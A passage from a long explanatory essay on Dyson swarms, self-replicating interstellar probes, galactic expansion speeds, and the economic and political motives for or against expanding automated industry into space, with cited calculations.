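| Binder's plastic solar panel | 100 grams | 180% | 2,600 years |

Armstrong and Sandberg suggested that the most likely design was the iron film, supported by a network of struts. The figures exclude the struts and the time needed to build up the power supply and finish the collectors. They also assume that every kilogram lifted becomes part of a collector. If half were waste, as in the original calculation, the times would double.

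One gram is close to the minimum because sunlight pushes on whatever it hits. The push and the Sun's gravity both weaken with the square of the distance, so the lightest collector that can stay in place weighs the same per square metre at any distance. *Ground to Dust*, by the astronomer Brian Lacki (2025), gives a formula that puts this minimum at 0.77 grams per square metre for a surface that absorbs all the light. Sunlight pushes a perfect mirror twice as hard, so its minimum is 1.53 grams, and a one-gram mirror would need extra weight to stay in place.

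A collector at exactly the minimum weight could hover without orbiting the Sun. Sandberg has since come to prefer foil collectors of this kind. In an online discussion, he wrote that they would need many orders of magnitude less material, so the largest asteroids would be enough and Mercury could stay intact. He also prefers to run heat engines on the sunlight, because they can use all its colours.

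Mining asteroids also reduces the heat problem. For bodies of equal density, the energy needed to lift a kilogram is proportional to the square of the radius, so an asteroid a tenth as wide as Mercury needs only a hundredth as much. Mining many asteroids at once also spreads the waste heat over a larger total surface. But sunlight in the asteroid belt is much weaker than at Mercury, so each collector there supplies less power for making the next one.

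The one-gram figure covers only the film, with no mass for turning sunlight into useful power, transmitting that power or steering the collector. The 26-year result therefore means that heat doesn't rule out building a swarm quickly, but neither it nor the original 31 years is a construction schedule.

### Collisions

The collectors would have to avoid one another in orbit. Armstrong and Sandberg write that this would require careful coordination but wouldn't be a major difficulty, because the collectors would have plenty of energy for small course corrections. Lacki examined what would happen if those corrections stopped.

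In a thick swarm with randomly arranged orbits, the average time before a collector hits another is roughly

t = P/(2πF)

where P is the time one orbit takes and F is the share of the Sun's light that the swarm blocks. For a complete swarm at the Earth's distance, this comes to about two months. At Mercury's distance, where an orbit takes 88 days, it is about two weeks. A swarm that blocked only 1% of the light at the Earth's distance would last about 16 years.

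The destruction would go much faster once it began. Collectors on differently tilted orbits collide at around 30 kilometres a second, and each collision throws out fragments that can destroy more collectors. Lacki's simulations suggest that this chain reaction would grind a complete, disordered swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun into small pieces in two to three days.

Instead of using random orbits, builders could put the collectors in circular rings, each at a slightly different distance from the Sun and tilted slightly more than the one before. Two rings of the same size with different tilts would always cross, so each ring would need its own distance. But the planets' gravity would gradually disturb this arrangement. Jupiter can stretch steeply tilted circular orbits into long ellipses that cross their neighbours, and Lacki calculates that it would destroy an untended swarm at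 the Earth's distance within a few hundred thousand years.

Maintenance could prevent this. The collectors could steer by tilting reflectors against the sunlight, which Lacki finds may provide enough push to counter the planets' influence. Self-replicating repair machines could also turn debris into new collectors, although they would have to replace the finest dust, which sunlight would blow away. *Dust to Dust* (Lacki, 2026) concludes that "a Dyson swarm is not a good monument", because it survives only while something looks after it. For people who want the energy, this upkeep is part of running the swarm. Given the two-month figure, however, a widespread steering failure could destroy the swarm if it left the orbits disordered.

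Hovering collectors would avoid the high speeds of crossing orbits. In *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026), the engineer Colin McInnes finds that such swarms are normally unstable, but that a dense enough cloud of reflectors could in principle keep itself stable. Lacki cautions that the balance might fail if the reflectors became dull or turned the wrong way. The Sun is also slowly brightening, which would push a hovering swarm out of the solar system within about 100,000 years unless the collectors adjusted.

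### What a swarm would do to the Earth

A swarm also gives off heat, and its temperature determines what kind of collector can work. At the Earth's distance, a complete sphere would settle at around 400 kelvin, or 127°C. pv magazine reports that even ideal solar panels could turn only about 25% of sunlight into electricity under those conditions. At Mercury's distance, the sphere would be about 630 kelvin, far too hot for ordinary solar panels, though heat engines might still work.

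Solar panels would be cooler farther from the Sun, but a swarm beyond the Earth's orbit would radiate some of its heat towards the Earth. According to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, a large complete sphere would warm the Earth by 140°C. A complete swarm inside the Earth's orbit would block the visible sunlight that plants need and replace it with infrared radiation.

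In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (2025), the solar-energy researcher Ian Marius Peters therefore looked for a partial swarm that would leave the Earth habitable. The swarm in his example would be 2.13 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is and cover 22% of the sky around the Sun. It would turn 4% of the Sun's output into electricity, or 1.56 × 10²⁵ watts, and warm the Earth by less than 3°C. That would still be a serious change in climate, comparable to the warming the planet is already heading for, and Peters expects people would need a way to control the Earth's temperature.

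This swarm would need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, about 40% of Mercury's mass and more than 50 times the mass of the asteroid belt. Spread over the swarm's area, the silicon would be about 0.2 millimetres thick, like an ordinary solar cell. Much thinner cells would need far less silicon. Peters told pv magazine that a project on this scale is, at least today, "absurd and comical".

His example still supplies about 40 of the 44 doublings without making the Earth uninhabitable. Known physics therefore allows people to capture a substantial share of the Sun's output, provided they keep the collectors under control, but it does not support a three-decade schedule for dismantling Mercury. Sandberg has said that his main difficulty is now working out how many of each kind of machine to build at each moment, rather than energy or heat, though neither of those is trivial. Binder's input-output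 tables address the same problem for industry on Earth using measurements of existing factories, but no such measurements exist for Mercury or the asteroids.

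## Travel between stars and the speed of spread

Once a Dyson swarm had captured the Sun's output, anyone who wanted more energy would have to go to other stars. The nearest is 4.2 light-years away. Voyager 1, which travels at about 17 kilometres a second, would take some 75,000 years to cover that distance. A faster ship needs far more energy, and a self-replicating one must also stop at its destination to mine material for its copies.

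### Freitas's probe

Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, worked out what a von Neumann probe would weigh and how long it would take to copy itself. He started from Project Daedalus, a British Interplanetary Society design for a fusion-powered ship that would fly past Barnard's star, six light-years away. Freitas doubled the payload to 1,000 tonnes and added enough fuel to stop.

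The ship would weigh 10.7 million tonnes, about 94% of it fuel. It would accelerate for four years to 12% of light speed, coast for 43 years and brake for another four.

1. It enters orbit around a small moon, about 100 kilometres across, of a giant planet like Jupiter. Smaller probes explore the rest of the system.
2. It lands about 500 tonnes of equipment on the moon, including a 443-tonne seed factory.
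3. Over 500 years, the seed grows into a factory of 346,000 tonnes.
4. The factory spends the next 500 years building one new ship. Robots dig up the moon for metals, while about 21 plants hanging from balloons in the planet's atmosphere collect fuel.

The first copy therefore takes 1,000 years and each later one takes 500. The long growth stage is worthwhile because the seed alone would need 390,000 years to build a ship. If the factory grew for 1,000 years instead of 500, it could build three ships every two years. Freitas's factory doubles only about every 52 years, whereas Binder's automated economy doubles about once a year.

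Electronics are the weak point here too. Freitas assumed that a tonne of robots could make 50 tonnes of ordinary parts a year but only about 30 kilograms of electronics. At that rate, the machines for making electronic parts would have weighed 709 tonnes, more than the whole seed. Freitas instead had some robots spend 267 years building more robots like themselves and then rearrange themselves into electronics makers. This works only if a machine that shapes metal and a machine that makes chips can share most of their components, which nobody has shown. Freitas meant the design to show plausibility, not to serve as a blueprint, and estimated its cost at roughly $100 trillion.

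### Why stopping is so expensive

A rocket moves by throwing material backwards. At speeds near that of light, the rocket equation is

Δv = c tanh((w/c) ln(m₀/m₁))

where Δv is the change in speed, c is the speed of light, w is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the mass with fuel and m₁ is the mass once the fuel has gone. Writing β for Δv/c and rearranging gives the mass ratio:

m₀/m₁ = ((1 + β)/(1 − β))^(c/2w)

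Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a fusion rocket's exhaust could reach 8.4% of light speed, which makes the exponent 5.93. For a ship travelling at half the speed of light, the fraction in brackets is 3 and the mass ratio is about 680. At 80% of light speed, the fraction is 9 and the mass ratio is about 457,000. A 30-gram replicator therefore needs a 20-kilogram rocket to stop from half the speed of light, and a 13.6-tonne rocket to stop from 80%.

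| Speed before braking | Antimatter rocket | Fusion rocket | Fission rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 79 grams | 20 kilograms | 31 tonnes |
| 80% | 208 grams | 13.6 tonnes | 32 million tonnes |
| 99% | 3.2 kilograms | 1.3 billion tonnes | more than the planet Jupiter |

The ship has to accelerate all its braking fuel along with its payload. If the 13.6-tonne probe also used a fusion rocket to reach 80% of light speed, the mass ratio would apply a second time, and the 30-gram replicator would need a ship of about 6 million tonnes. Freitas's ship has the same problem at a lower speed. Stopping 1,000 tonnes takes a ship of 107,000 tonnes, and accelerating that ship multiplies the mass by another hundred.

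Armstrong and Sandberg avoid the second multiplication by using fixed launchers, such as long magnetic guns powered by the Dyson swarm, to accelerate the probe, so it carries fuel only for braking. They name the rockets' energy efficiency as one of the two weakest assumptions in their design. By the rocket equation, if the fusion rocket got half as much energy from its fuel, stopping 30 grams from 80% of light speed would take about 3,000 tonnes instead of 13.6. A probe might also brake without fuel by dragging a magnetic field through the thin gas of the galaxy it was entering, but they left this out to keep the estimate conservative.

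### Six hours of the Sun's output

Armstrong and Sandberg then calculated the energy needed to send probes to every reachable galaxy. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so the most distant galaxies are receding too fast for any probe to catch. Faster probes can reach more of the others. The power comes from their Mercury swarm, and half of it becomes the probes' kinetic energy.

| | Fission | Fusion | Antimatter | No rocket |
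|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch mass | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kilograms | 1 kilogram |
| Speed | 50% of light speed | 80% | 99% | 99% |
| Galaxies within reach | 116 million | 762 million | 4.1 billion | 4.1 billion |
| Probes sent to each | 2 | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| Time to power the launches, 30-gram replicator | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours | 24 minutes |
| Time to power the launches, 500-tonne replicator | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years | 754 years |

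The probes without rockets rely on the expansion of the universe to slow them relative to very distant galaxies, so they would suit only the farthest targets.

At its present rate of energy use, humanity would take about 14 billion years to use as much energy as the Sun puts out in six hours. That amount is still a small share of what a finished swarm could collect, and Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that a civilisation spread over a few stars could launch the probes as a side project.

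That conclusion depends on the replicator's mass being only 30 grams. Launch energy is proportional to mass, so in the fusion case a one-kilogram replicator would need more than eight days of sunlight, compared with six hours for 30 grams, and a one-tonne replicator would need about 23 years. A 500-tonne replicator, roughly the mass of the equipment that Freitas's ship lands, would need 11,400 years.

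Nobody knows how to design a 30-gram machine that can land on an asteroid, extract metals and build an industry. Armstrong and Sandberg got this figure by starting with seeds and acorns and adding mass for AI and manipulator arms. They show that a machine this small could store the data it needs, because DNA can hold about 10²¹ bits per gram, but it would also have to process that data, power itself and work on rock. Hein and Baxter estimate that a spacecraft with as much computing power as a human brain would weigh dozens to hundreds of tonnes in the 2050s, if computers keep improving at the rate they assumed in 2018.

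The project would still be possible with heavy replicators. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest aiming at clusters of galaxies and spreading out from there, which could cut the energy needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Fusion launches of 500-tonne replicators would then use between 11 and 114 years of the Sun's output. A very patient civilisation might be able to collect that much energy, but no longer within hours.

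#### Dust

The other weak assumption is about dust. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing little more than a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade, which Armstrong and Sandberg take as the most a probe can survive. The number of probes needed for one to arrive is

R = e^(dAρ)

where d is the distance, A is the area the probe presents to oncoming dust and ρ is the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. With an area of one square centimetre, they get R = 31 for the farthest galaxies and round it up to 40.

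Their preprint gives the maximum distance here as 4.09 megaparsecs, but according to its table of reachable distances the unit should be gigaparsecs, which are a thousand times larger. (A parsec is 3.26 light-years.) The error doesn't affect the calculation, which gives R as about 31. That result requires gigaparsecs, because nearly every probe would arrive if the distance were only 4.09 megaparsecs.

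R grows exponentially with both the amount of dust and the area the probe presents to it. Ten times as much dust would raise R from 31 to about 700 trillion, and so would presenting ten square centimetres instead of one. The area is a serious problem for the fusion probe. If its 15 tonnes of rocket and fuel had the density of water, it would have to be 150 kilometres long to present only one square centimetre. A needle one kilometre long would meet dozens of dangerous grains on the way to the farthest galaxies it could reach, so the probe would need a good shield. Armstrong and Sandberg mention a light screen flying ahead to break up the grains, with a magnetic field behind it to deflect the fragments, but they don't include the shield's mass.

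### How fast the frontier moves

Crossing our own galaxy is easier because probes can stop along the way and build more. Suppose each probe flies a distance d at speed v and then takes a time T to build the next one. The frontier, meaning the outer edge of the region the probes have reached, advances by d every d/v + T years, so its speed is

V = d/(d/v + T)

With hops of 10 light-years at a tenth of light speed, each flight takes 100 years. If replication then takes 500 years, the frontier moves 10 light-years every 600 years, or 1.7% of light speed. It crosses the galaxy's 100,000 light-years in 6 million years.

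| Length of hop | Speed of ship | Replication time | Time to cross the galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light-years | 10% of light speed | 500 years | 6 million years |
| 10 light-years | 50% | 500 years | 5.2 million years |
| 10 light-years | 1% | 500 years | 15 million years |
| 10 light-years | 10% | 5 years | 1.05 million years |
| 10 light-years | 10% | 10,000 years | 101 million years |
| 100 light-years | 10% | 500 years | 1.5 million years |

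With these hops, making the ships five times faster saves little time, because building takes up most of it. Faster factories or longer hops help much more. Armstrong and Sandberg would send probes directly to almost every star. This needs only two or three generations of probes and takes little longer than the flight itself.

The formula also assumes that enough probes survive. As Ellery notes, expansion continues as long as probes replicate faster than they fail. If each probe sends out two copies and 60% of them fail, the average probe has 0.8 successors and the expansion dies out. Freitas thought a factory might last 5,000 years and build nine ships. Expansion could then continue even if eight of every nine ships failed.

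Ordinary probes can explore nearby stars faster than self-replicating ones. Valdes and Freitas (1980), in *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration*, compared one self-replicating probe with a home factory that builds an ordinary probe every ten years. If each ordinary probe visits one star, they return information faster until they have explored about 1,000 stars, out to roughly 100 light-years. Ordinary probes that visit many stars in turn can remain competitive for longer, but replicators are faster beyond about a million stars, or 1,000 light-years.

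#### Earlier estimates

The physicist Frank Tipler made self-replicating probes famous in the early 1980s. People often credit him with the idea, but *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a book Freitas co-wrote, points out that Freitas's engineering study came first.

Later papers report different early estimates of the time needed to fill the galaxy. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) cites Tipler, Michael Hart and Eric Jones for a range of 4 million to 300 million years. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019) attributes an estimate of about 650,000 years to both Hart and Tipler, which is the time a ship would take to fly 65,000 light-years at a tenth of light speed without stopping to build anything.

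In Jones's 1978 simulation, people had to populate each new world before sending ships onwards, and the frontier moved at only 6% of the ships' speed. Wiley replies that a civilisation of computers wouldn't have to wait for a population to grow, so it could settle the galaxy as quickly as it explored it. William Newman and Carl Sagan found in 1981 that filling the galaxy could take longer than its age of about 10 billion years under the slowest assumptions about population growth. Their result concerns people who rarely move, so it doesn't apply to machines built to spread.

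#### Gravitational slingshots

A probe can gain speed without fuel by swinging past a moving star. It leaves at the same speed relative to the star as it arrived, but in a different direction, so its speed relative to the galaxy can rise. Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, simulated this with probes that start at about 9 kilometres a second. A single probe using slingshots took about 100 million years to visit 200,000 stars, and self-replicating probes took about 1 million years. Slingshots stop helping at around 1% of light speed, because a star's gravity barely bends the path of a faster probe.

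Nicholson and Forgan extrapolate that covering the whole galaxy would take about 10 million years with slingshots and 100 million with engines alone. The engine-only figure can't be right for probes that never exceed 9 kilometres a second, because they would need more than 3 billion years to fly 100,000 light-years in a straight line. The extrapolation is based on the number of stars, not the galaxy's width. The slingshot figure is also optimistic, because it would require the probes to average 1% of light speed, which is their maximum.

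They also assume that replication takes no extra time, because each probe gathers enough gas between stars to build its copy. Interstellar gas is far too thin for that. At a density of one hydrogen atom per cubic centimetre, a probe with a collecting area of ten square metres would gather about half a gram per parsec.

#### Moving stars

Stars drift relative to one another, and Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues included this motion in their model. The motion matters most when probes have a short range or few stars are suitable. Near the Sun, a cube 10 light-years on a side contains about 2.3 stars. If the stars stood still, probes with a range of 10 light-years could get from almost any suitable star to any other only when at least 38% of stars were suitable. If only 1% were suitable, the probes would need a range of about 34 light-years.

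Because stars move, a stranded settlement can wait until a suitable star drifts into range. The fastest stars travel at about 100 kilometres a second relative to their neighbours, which would carry a settlement across the galaxy in about 300 million years. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues treat this time as an upper limit, whatever the speed and range of the probes. The estimate is rough, leaves out the galaxy's rotation, and assumes that settlements survive and keep launching probes. Even so, 300 million years is only about 3% of the galaxy's age, so slow ships alone would not prevent machines from filling the galaxy.

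### Why exponential growth must end

At first, the number of probes can double with each generation. But new probes need new stars, and the number of stars within reach grows much more slowly. If the frontier moves at a constant speed V, the volume behind it after time t is

(4π/3)(Vt)³

The number of stars within reach grows as the cube of time, so each doubling adds 26% to the time already spent. After 1,000 years the next doubling takes 260 years, and after a million years it takes 260,000. The probes with 10-light-year hops and 500-year replication could double every 600 years for about 15 generations, or 9,000 years, before they had used every star within reach. For the rest of the 6 million years, only probes near the frontier would find unused stars.

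A fast-growing economy reaches this limit much sooner. If human energy use doubled every year, it would equal the Sun's total output after 44 years. The table continues from that point and assumes an impossible best case, in which industry spreads at the speed of light and uses each star as soon as it arrives.

| Years after using all the Sun's output | Suns needed | Stars within reach |
|---|---|---|
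| 4 | 16 | only the Sun |
| 10 | about 1,000 | about 10 |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 80 |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | about 1,200 |
| 76 | 7.6 × 10²² | about 4,200 |

If the economy kept doubling every year after industry had used up the Sun, it would need 16 Suns before a light signal could reach the nearest star, and after 76 years it would need more stars than the visible universe contains. Yearly doubling can therefore last for decades inside the solar system, but it has to end almost as soon as industry has used up the Sun. Even at the historical rate of one doubling every 29 years, demand would overtake expansion at light speed after about 600 years.

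Over longer distances, growth slows further. The galaxy is a disc, so once the frontier reaches its upper and lower edges, the number of stars within reach grows only as the square of time. Between galaxies, the expansion of the universe gets in the way. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, writes the reachable volume as

(4π/3)(∫ u dt/a(t))³

where u is the speed of the frontier and a(t) measures how much the universe has expanded. As a(t) grows, each additional year adds less to the integral. If the expansion keeps accelerating, the total approaches a fixed limit, which is why Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes can reach only 4.1 billion galaxies however long they travel. Kipping notes that Tipler suggested in 1980 that such machines should have filled most of the universe by now, but never published a calculation that allowed for this expansion.

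### Osmanov's microscopic probes

Models that leave out such limits soon give absurd numbers. Osmanov (2019), in *On the interstellar Von Neumann micro self-reproducing probes*, considers spherical probes with a radius of 0.1 micrometres, smaller than most bacteria. They fly through a dense interstellar cloud at 1% of light speed and build copies from the gas they hit. Small probes can copy themselves faster because the gas they collect depends on their area, while the material they need depends on their volume. A probe of this size collects its own mass in about 6.2 years, whereas one a centimetre across would add less than 0.1% to its mass while travelling a parsec.

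The number of probes doubles every 6.2 years in this model, so 100 of them become about 6 × 10³³ in 650 years. Osmanov gives the distance covered as about one parsec, but 650 years at 1% of light speed is two parsecs. Halving the travel time to match one parsec would reduce the total to about 7 × 10¹⁷ probes.

Because each probe is so small, 6 × 10³³ of them would weigh only about 10¹⁵ kilograms, as much as a comet a few kilometres across. If they kept doubling for another 315 years, they would weigh as much as the Sun, and by year 1,300 they would outweigh the galaxy. Long before that, they would have run out of gas or started to block one another's supply of it.

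The model also treats every hydrogen atom as building material, although its example material is graphene, which is pure carbon. Based on figures in Freitas's 1980 study, carbon makes up only about 0.34% of ordinary cosmic matter by mass. Unless the probes could fuse hydrogen into carbon, each would need about 1,800 years to collect enough carbon for one copy, so the original 100 probes would not double in number within 650 years.

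## Whether anyone would have reason to expand

Self-replicating probes could cross the galaxy in a few million years, but someone would have to want to send them. Motive would also matter much earlier, for industrial growth on Earth. Companies make things to sell, and if industry doubled every year, they would have about a thousand times as much to sell after ten years.

### The demand objection

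In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Imas illustrates the problem with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners. Each owner consumes ten fish and ten coconuts a day and wants no more. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing, so they buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 fish and coconuts, but the owners want only 200, so most of the machines stand idle and nobody builds more.

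In a numerical version, workers spend 90% of any extra income and owners spend 20%. When labour's share of income drops from 60% to 5%, output falls by 48%, even though prices have fallen by 30%. This result assumes that nobody invests what the owners save. Normally, interest rates would fall until borrowers put the savings to use. But investment would have to rise from 15% of output to more than half, and Imas finds that the slump can persist if interest rates can't fall far enough for that to happen. He thinks an outright fall in output is unlikely, since people keep finding new things to want and governments could give everyone a share of the income from capital.

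Companies might automate even if they foresaw weak demand. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a company that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving but bears only part of the lost spending, because the worker also bought from its competitors. Under plausible assumptions, spending by owners makes up for some of this loss but not all of it. The economist Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, also warns that automation limits people's ability to buy what it produces.

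Growth models usually rule out this problem by assumption. For example, *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) acknowledges that its model sets saving equal to investment, so displaced workers can't cause a recession. In the Y = AK model, too, whatever people don't consume becomes new capital.

People's ordinary wants could still justify several doublings of physical output. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's output, or a little over three doublings. New products could add more. But if eight billion people shared the Sun's whole output, each would have more than 2,000 times as much power as all of humanity uses now. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, doubts that material living standards differ much even between people earning $500,000 and $5 million a year. The desire to consume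 more is therefore a much stronger reason for the early doublings than for the 44th.

### Why owners might keep investing

One reply is that machines can be the customers. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Korinek, 2018), people absorb consumption spending, machines absorb investment spending, and an economy of machines alone is feasible. The introduction to Korinek's lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI* describes an economy "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines".

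Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when such an economy could pay for its own growth. At first, workers' savings help to fund automation, so automating too quickly can reduce the savings available for more of it. "Breakaway" comes when savings from the income of machines and other capital are enough to fund automation without workers' savings. The model assumes that people save a fixed share of each kind of income, so it can show that owners could afford to keep investing but not that they would want to.

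The standard economic model of saving does include a motive, which is to consume more later. Under this model, consumption grows at the rate

g = (r − ρ)/η

where r is the return on capital, ρ measures impatience and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. Economists usually put η between 1 and 2. With r at Binder's 0.59, ρ at 0.1 and η at 1.5, consumption doubles about every two years. If people already had nearly everything they wanted and η were 20, it would double every 28 years. The usual estimates of η come from people whose incomes change by modest amounts, so they are weak evidence about people a thousand times richer. Standard economics therefore supports heavy reinvestment only while somebody wants what the machines will eventually produce.

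Rivalry between states could last longer than that, because military strength depends on having more than an opponent. Suppose two countries start with equal industries, and one reinvests everything and grows at 0.59 a year, while the other reinvests half and grows half as fast. After ten years the first has 19 times as much industry. Each country therefore has reason to reinvest more, whether or not its citizens want the products. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* suggests that having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. The theory of arms races supports this reply, at least until one side wins or both agree to stop. Rivalry between companies is a weaker motive, since companies rarely build factories unless they expect to sell the output.

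Some owners might also have aims that no amount of industry would satisfy, such as building monuments, doing science or creating as many happy lives as possible. Standard economics takes people's aims as given, so it allows this motive without predicting it. If one such owner held a thousandth of all capital and reinvested everything at 0.59 a year, while everyone else's capital grew at 0.32, that owner would hold half of all capital after about 26 years. Taxes or confiscation could prevent this. But Binder warns that rulers could ignore citizens they no longer need as taxpayers or soldiers, in which case the aims of a few people might decide what the machines build.

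### Interest on a journey between stars

Someone who wants to expand still has to choose between sending a probe now and investing at home. Krugman (2010), in *The Theory of Interstellar Trade*, which he wrote in 1978 and called "a serious analysis of a ridiculous subject", treats a trading voyage as an investment. If the journey takes N years each way and the interest rate is r, the cargo that comes back must be worth at least

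cost × (1 + r)^(2N)

Time passes more slowly on a fast ship, so Krugman asked which clock a merchant should use to calculate interest on a voyage. A trip to a star eight light-years away at 80% of light speed takes ten years by clocks on the planets and six by the ship's clock. The merchant could instead have bought a bond at home, which would have earned interest for the full 20 years of the round trip. At 5% interest, the voyage must therefore return 2.65 times its cost to match the bond, rather than the 1.80 times calculated from the 12 years that pass on the ship.

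The same test applies to any project that pays off once, after 100 years.

| Return available at home | Multiple of its cost the project must return |
|---|---|
| 1% a year | 2.7 |
| 5% a year | about 130 |
| 0.59 a year, continuously | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 0.59 until industry uses all the Sun's output, then 1% | 3 × 10¹³ |

If industry at home grew at 0.59 a year for a century, a kilogram of machinery sent to another star would have to return about seven times the mass of the Earth. The last row is more realistic, because industry growing at 0.59 a year would reach the Sun's whole output after about 52 years. Even so, investors would do far better to build at home first. If they launched after growth had slowed to 1%, the project would need to return only 2.7 times the original investment.

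Expansion can then be the better investment. Suppose fixed launchers accelerate a ship to 12% of light speed, and the ship's mass is 107,000 tonnes, enough for Freitas's 1,000-tonne payload to stop at its destination. The ship's kinetic energy is about 7 × 10²² joules, which the Sun emits in a fifth of a millisecond. If settlers take 1,000 years to capture the output of a similar star, they collect 170 billion times the launch energy in the following year. That beats investing the energy at home if the return at home is below 2.6% a year. If the project used a thousand times as much energy, the threshold would still be 1.9%.

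Those figures give energy at the other star the same value as energy at home, but an investor who stays behind can't easily use the distant energy. Krugman's proof that trade would equalise interest rates between two planets requires valuable cargo to travel in both directions, and a probe that sends back only data doesn't meet that condition. The reversal therefore applies mainly to people who plan to go themselves or who care about what happens there.

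Most people might have little interest in distant stars. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that beings with finite lives would pay for probes to nearby stars but wouldn't need probes that reproduce forever, because distant stars are less of a military threat and each new system adds less to science. At 1% of light speed and with 500 years to build each copy, reaching a star 200 light-years away takes 40,000 years. Kowald guesses that even people who had stopped ageing would live for only a few thousand years. The argument is good for ordinary research budgets but weaker for religions, governments or AI systems with longer plans, and weaker still if the first probes keep copying themselves without further funding.

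### Settlers selected for speed

Once many independent groups are expanding, what the average settler wants may matter less than what the fastest settlers want. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled this to help explain why we see no aliens. In the model, "seeds" land at stars or other useful places, grow into colonies and launch more seeds. The number of successful seeds from each colony is

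G = R/(C × A)

where R is the colony's resources after paying the fixed cost of a launch site, C is the cost of one more seed and A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the flight.

If a colony can launch 1,000 seeds and ten usually survive, its descendants could leave sooner or fly faster, lose more seeds on the way and still avoid dying out. Any group that did so would pull ahead of the rest. This race continues until G, the average number of surviving seeds per colony, falls to one at the frontier, where colonies spend nearly everything they have on moving on.

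In Hanson's model, settlers take the resources that support fast growth, then leave. Hanson compares this to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Collecting most of a star's light would probably take too long for these settlers, so this kind of expansion might leave few Dyson swarms behind. In the cases Hanson could solve, colonies also wait until their own growth has begun to slow before sending out any seeds.

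These conclusions depend on several assumptions:

- Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so it belongs to whoever arrives first.
- Settlers' values vary or can change, and each colony chooses its own strategy.
- Technology has stopped improving.
- The expansion has gone on long enough for the fastest strategy to dominate the frontier.
- Settlers who fall behind keep the values of their ancestors at the frontier.

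The last assumption is easy to doubt. A star like the Sun shines for billions of years, so settlers could send out their seeds first and then use the star for something else. Hanson acknowledges that slower settlers with other values might follow and use what the first wave left behind. If they moved at less than 79% of the first wave's speed, they would have reached less than half the volume it had reached at any given time.

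Hanson (2008) argues that how strongly our descendants coordinate will determine whether they strip their surroundings of resources or disturb them as little as possible. A coordinated civilisation could assign stars before anyone launched, so arriving first would bring no advantage. It could then send slower ships that need fewer resources and use more of each star's energy for the people or machines living there. It might still hurry towards distant galaxies, because the expansion of the universe will eventually put them out of reach.

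Such an agreement would have to be in place before the launches, because punishing a colony could take centuries. Designers could build the rules into every probe, but they would have to ensure the rules survived copying.

### Could restraint hold?

Binder thinks that preventing an industrial explosion would be very hard even on Earth. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to a neighboring state. If the United States gave them up and China didn't, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the technology. The temptation to use it would never go away, and Binder thinks someone would give in.

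The arithmetic partly supports him. If a country with 1% of world output grew at 0.59 a year while the rest grew at 3%, it would match all the others combined after about eight years. But no small country has the whole supply chain, so it would have to import advanced chips or the chip-printing machines that only ASML makes. A few governments could cut off these imports, and they would have years to act, because new mines, power stations and steelworks are hard to hide. Binder himself reports that the US government has already temporarily restricted exports of an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

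Nuclear weapons are a useful but imperfect precedent for restricting automated factories. Many countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have them, so treaties, inspections and threats have limited their spread without stopping it. Automated factories would be harder to restrict because they would also make houses, medicines and consumer goods. A treaty that capped how fast they grew might attract more support than one that banned them.

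Rivals might also prefer a deal to a race that either could lose. In a podcast episode, Forethought discusses the advantages of industrialising the solar system first, including access to scarce orbital slots and more chances to improve designs. It suggests these advantages could shape a bargain between the United States and China even if no space race happened.

Competition could also end with one country in control. Binder notes that if economies double every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much as its rival. A country that turned such a lead into lasting control could forbid anyone else to expand further, or it could expand unopposed. So although one permissive state may be enough to start an industrial explosion, a dominant state could limit how far it goes.

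Restraint from interstellar expansion would have to last much longer. If there were a 1% chance each century that someone launched a successful self-replicating probe, the chance of at least one such launch would reach 50% after about 6,900 years. A government that watched every large launcher in the solar system might keep the risk much lower, and there would be few to watch as long as launches needed a Dyson swarm. If replicators weighed only 30 grams and small groups could launch them, it would be far harder to stop everyone.

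### Ethical motives

Some people believe that expansion is a moral duty. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that delaying space settlement causes an enormous loss if possible future lives count as much as present ones. He considers a cluster of galaxies with about 10¹³ stars and room for ten billion people around each. If each person lived for a century, every second of delay would mean about 30 trillion fewer lives.

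Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than expanding quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay loses only a tiny share of the possible total, whereas extinction loses all of it. He calculates that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. People who accept his argument therefore have a reason to expand eventually, and a strong reason to support going slowly if moving quickly is dangerous.

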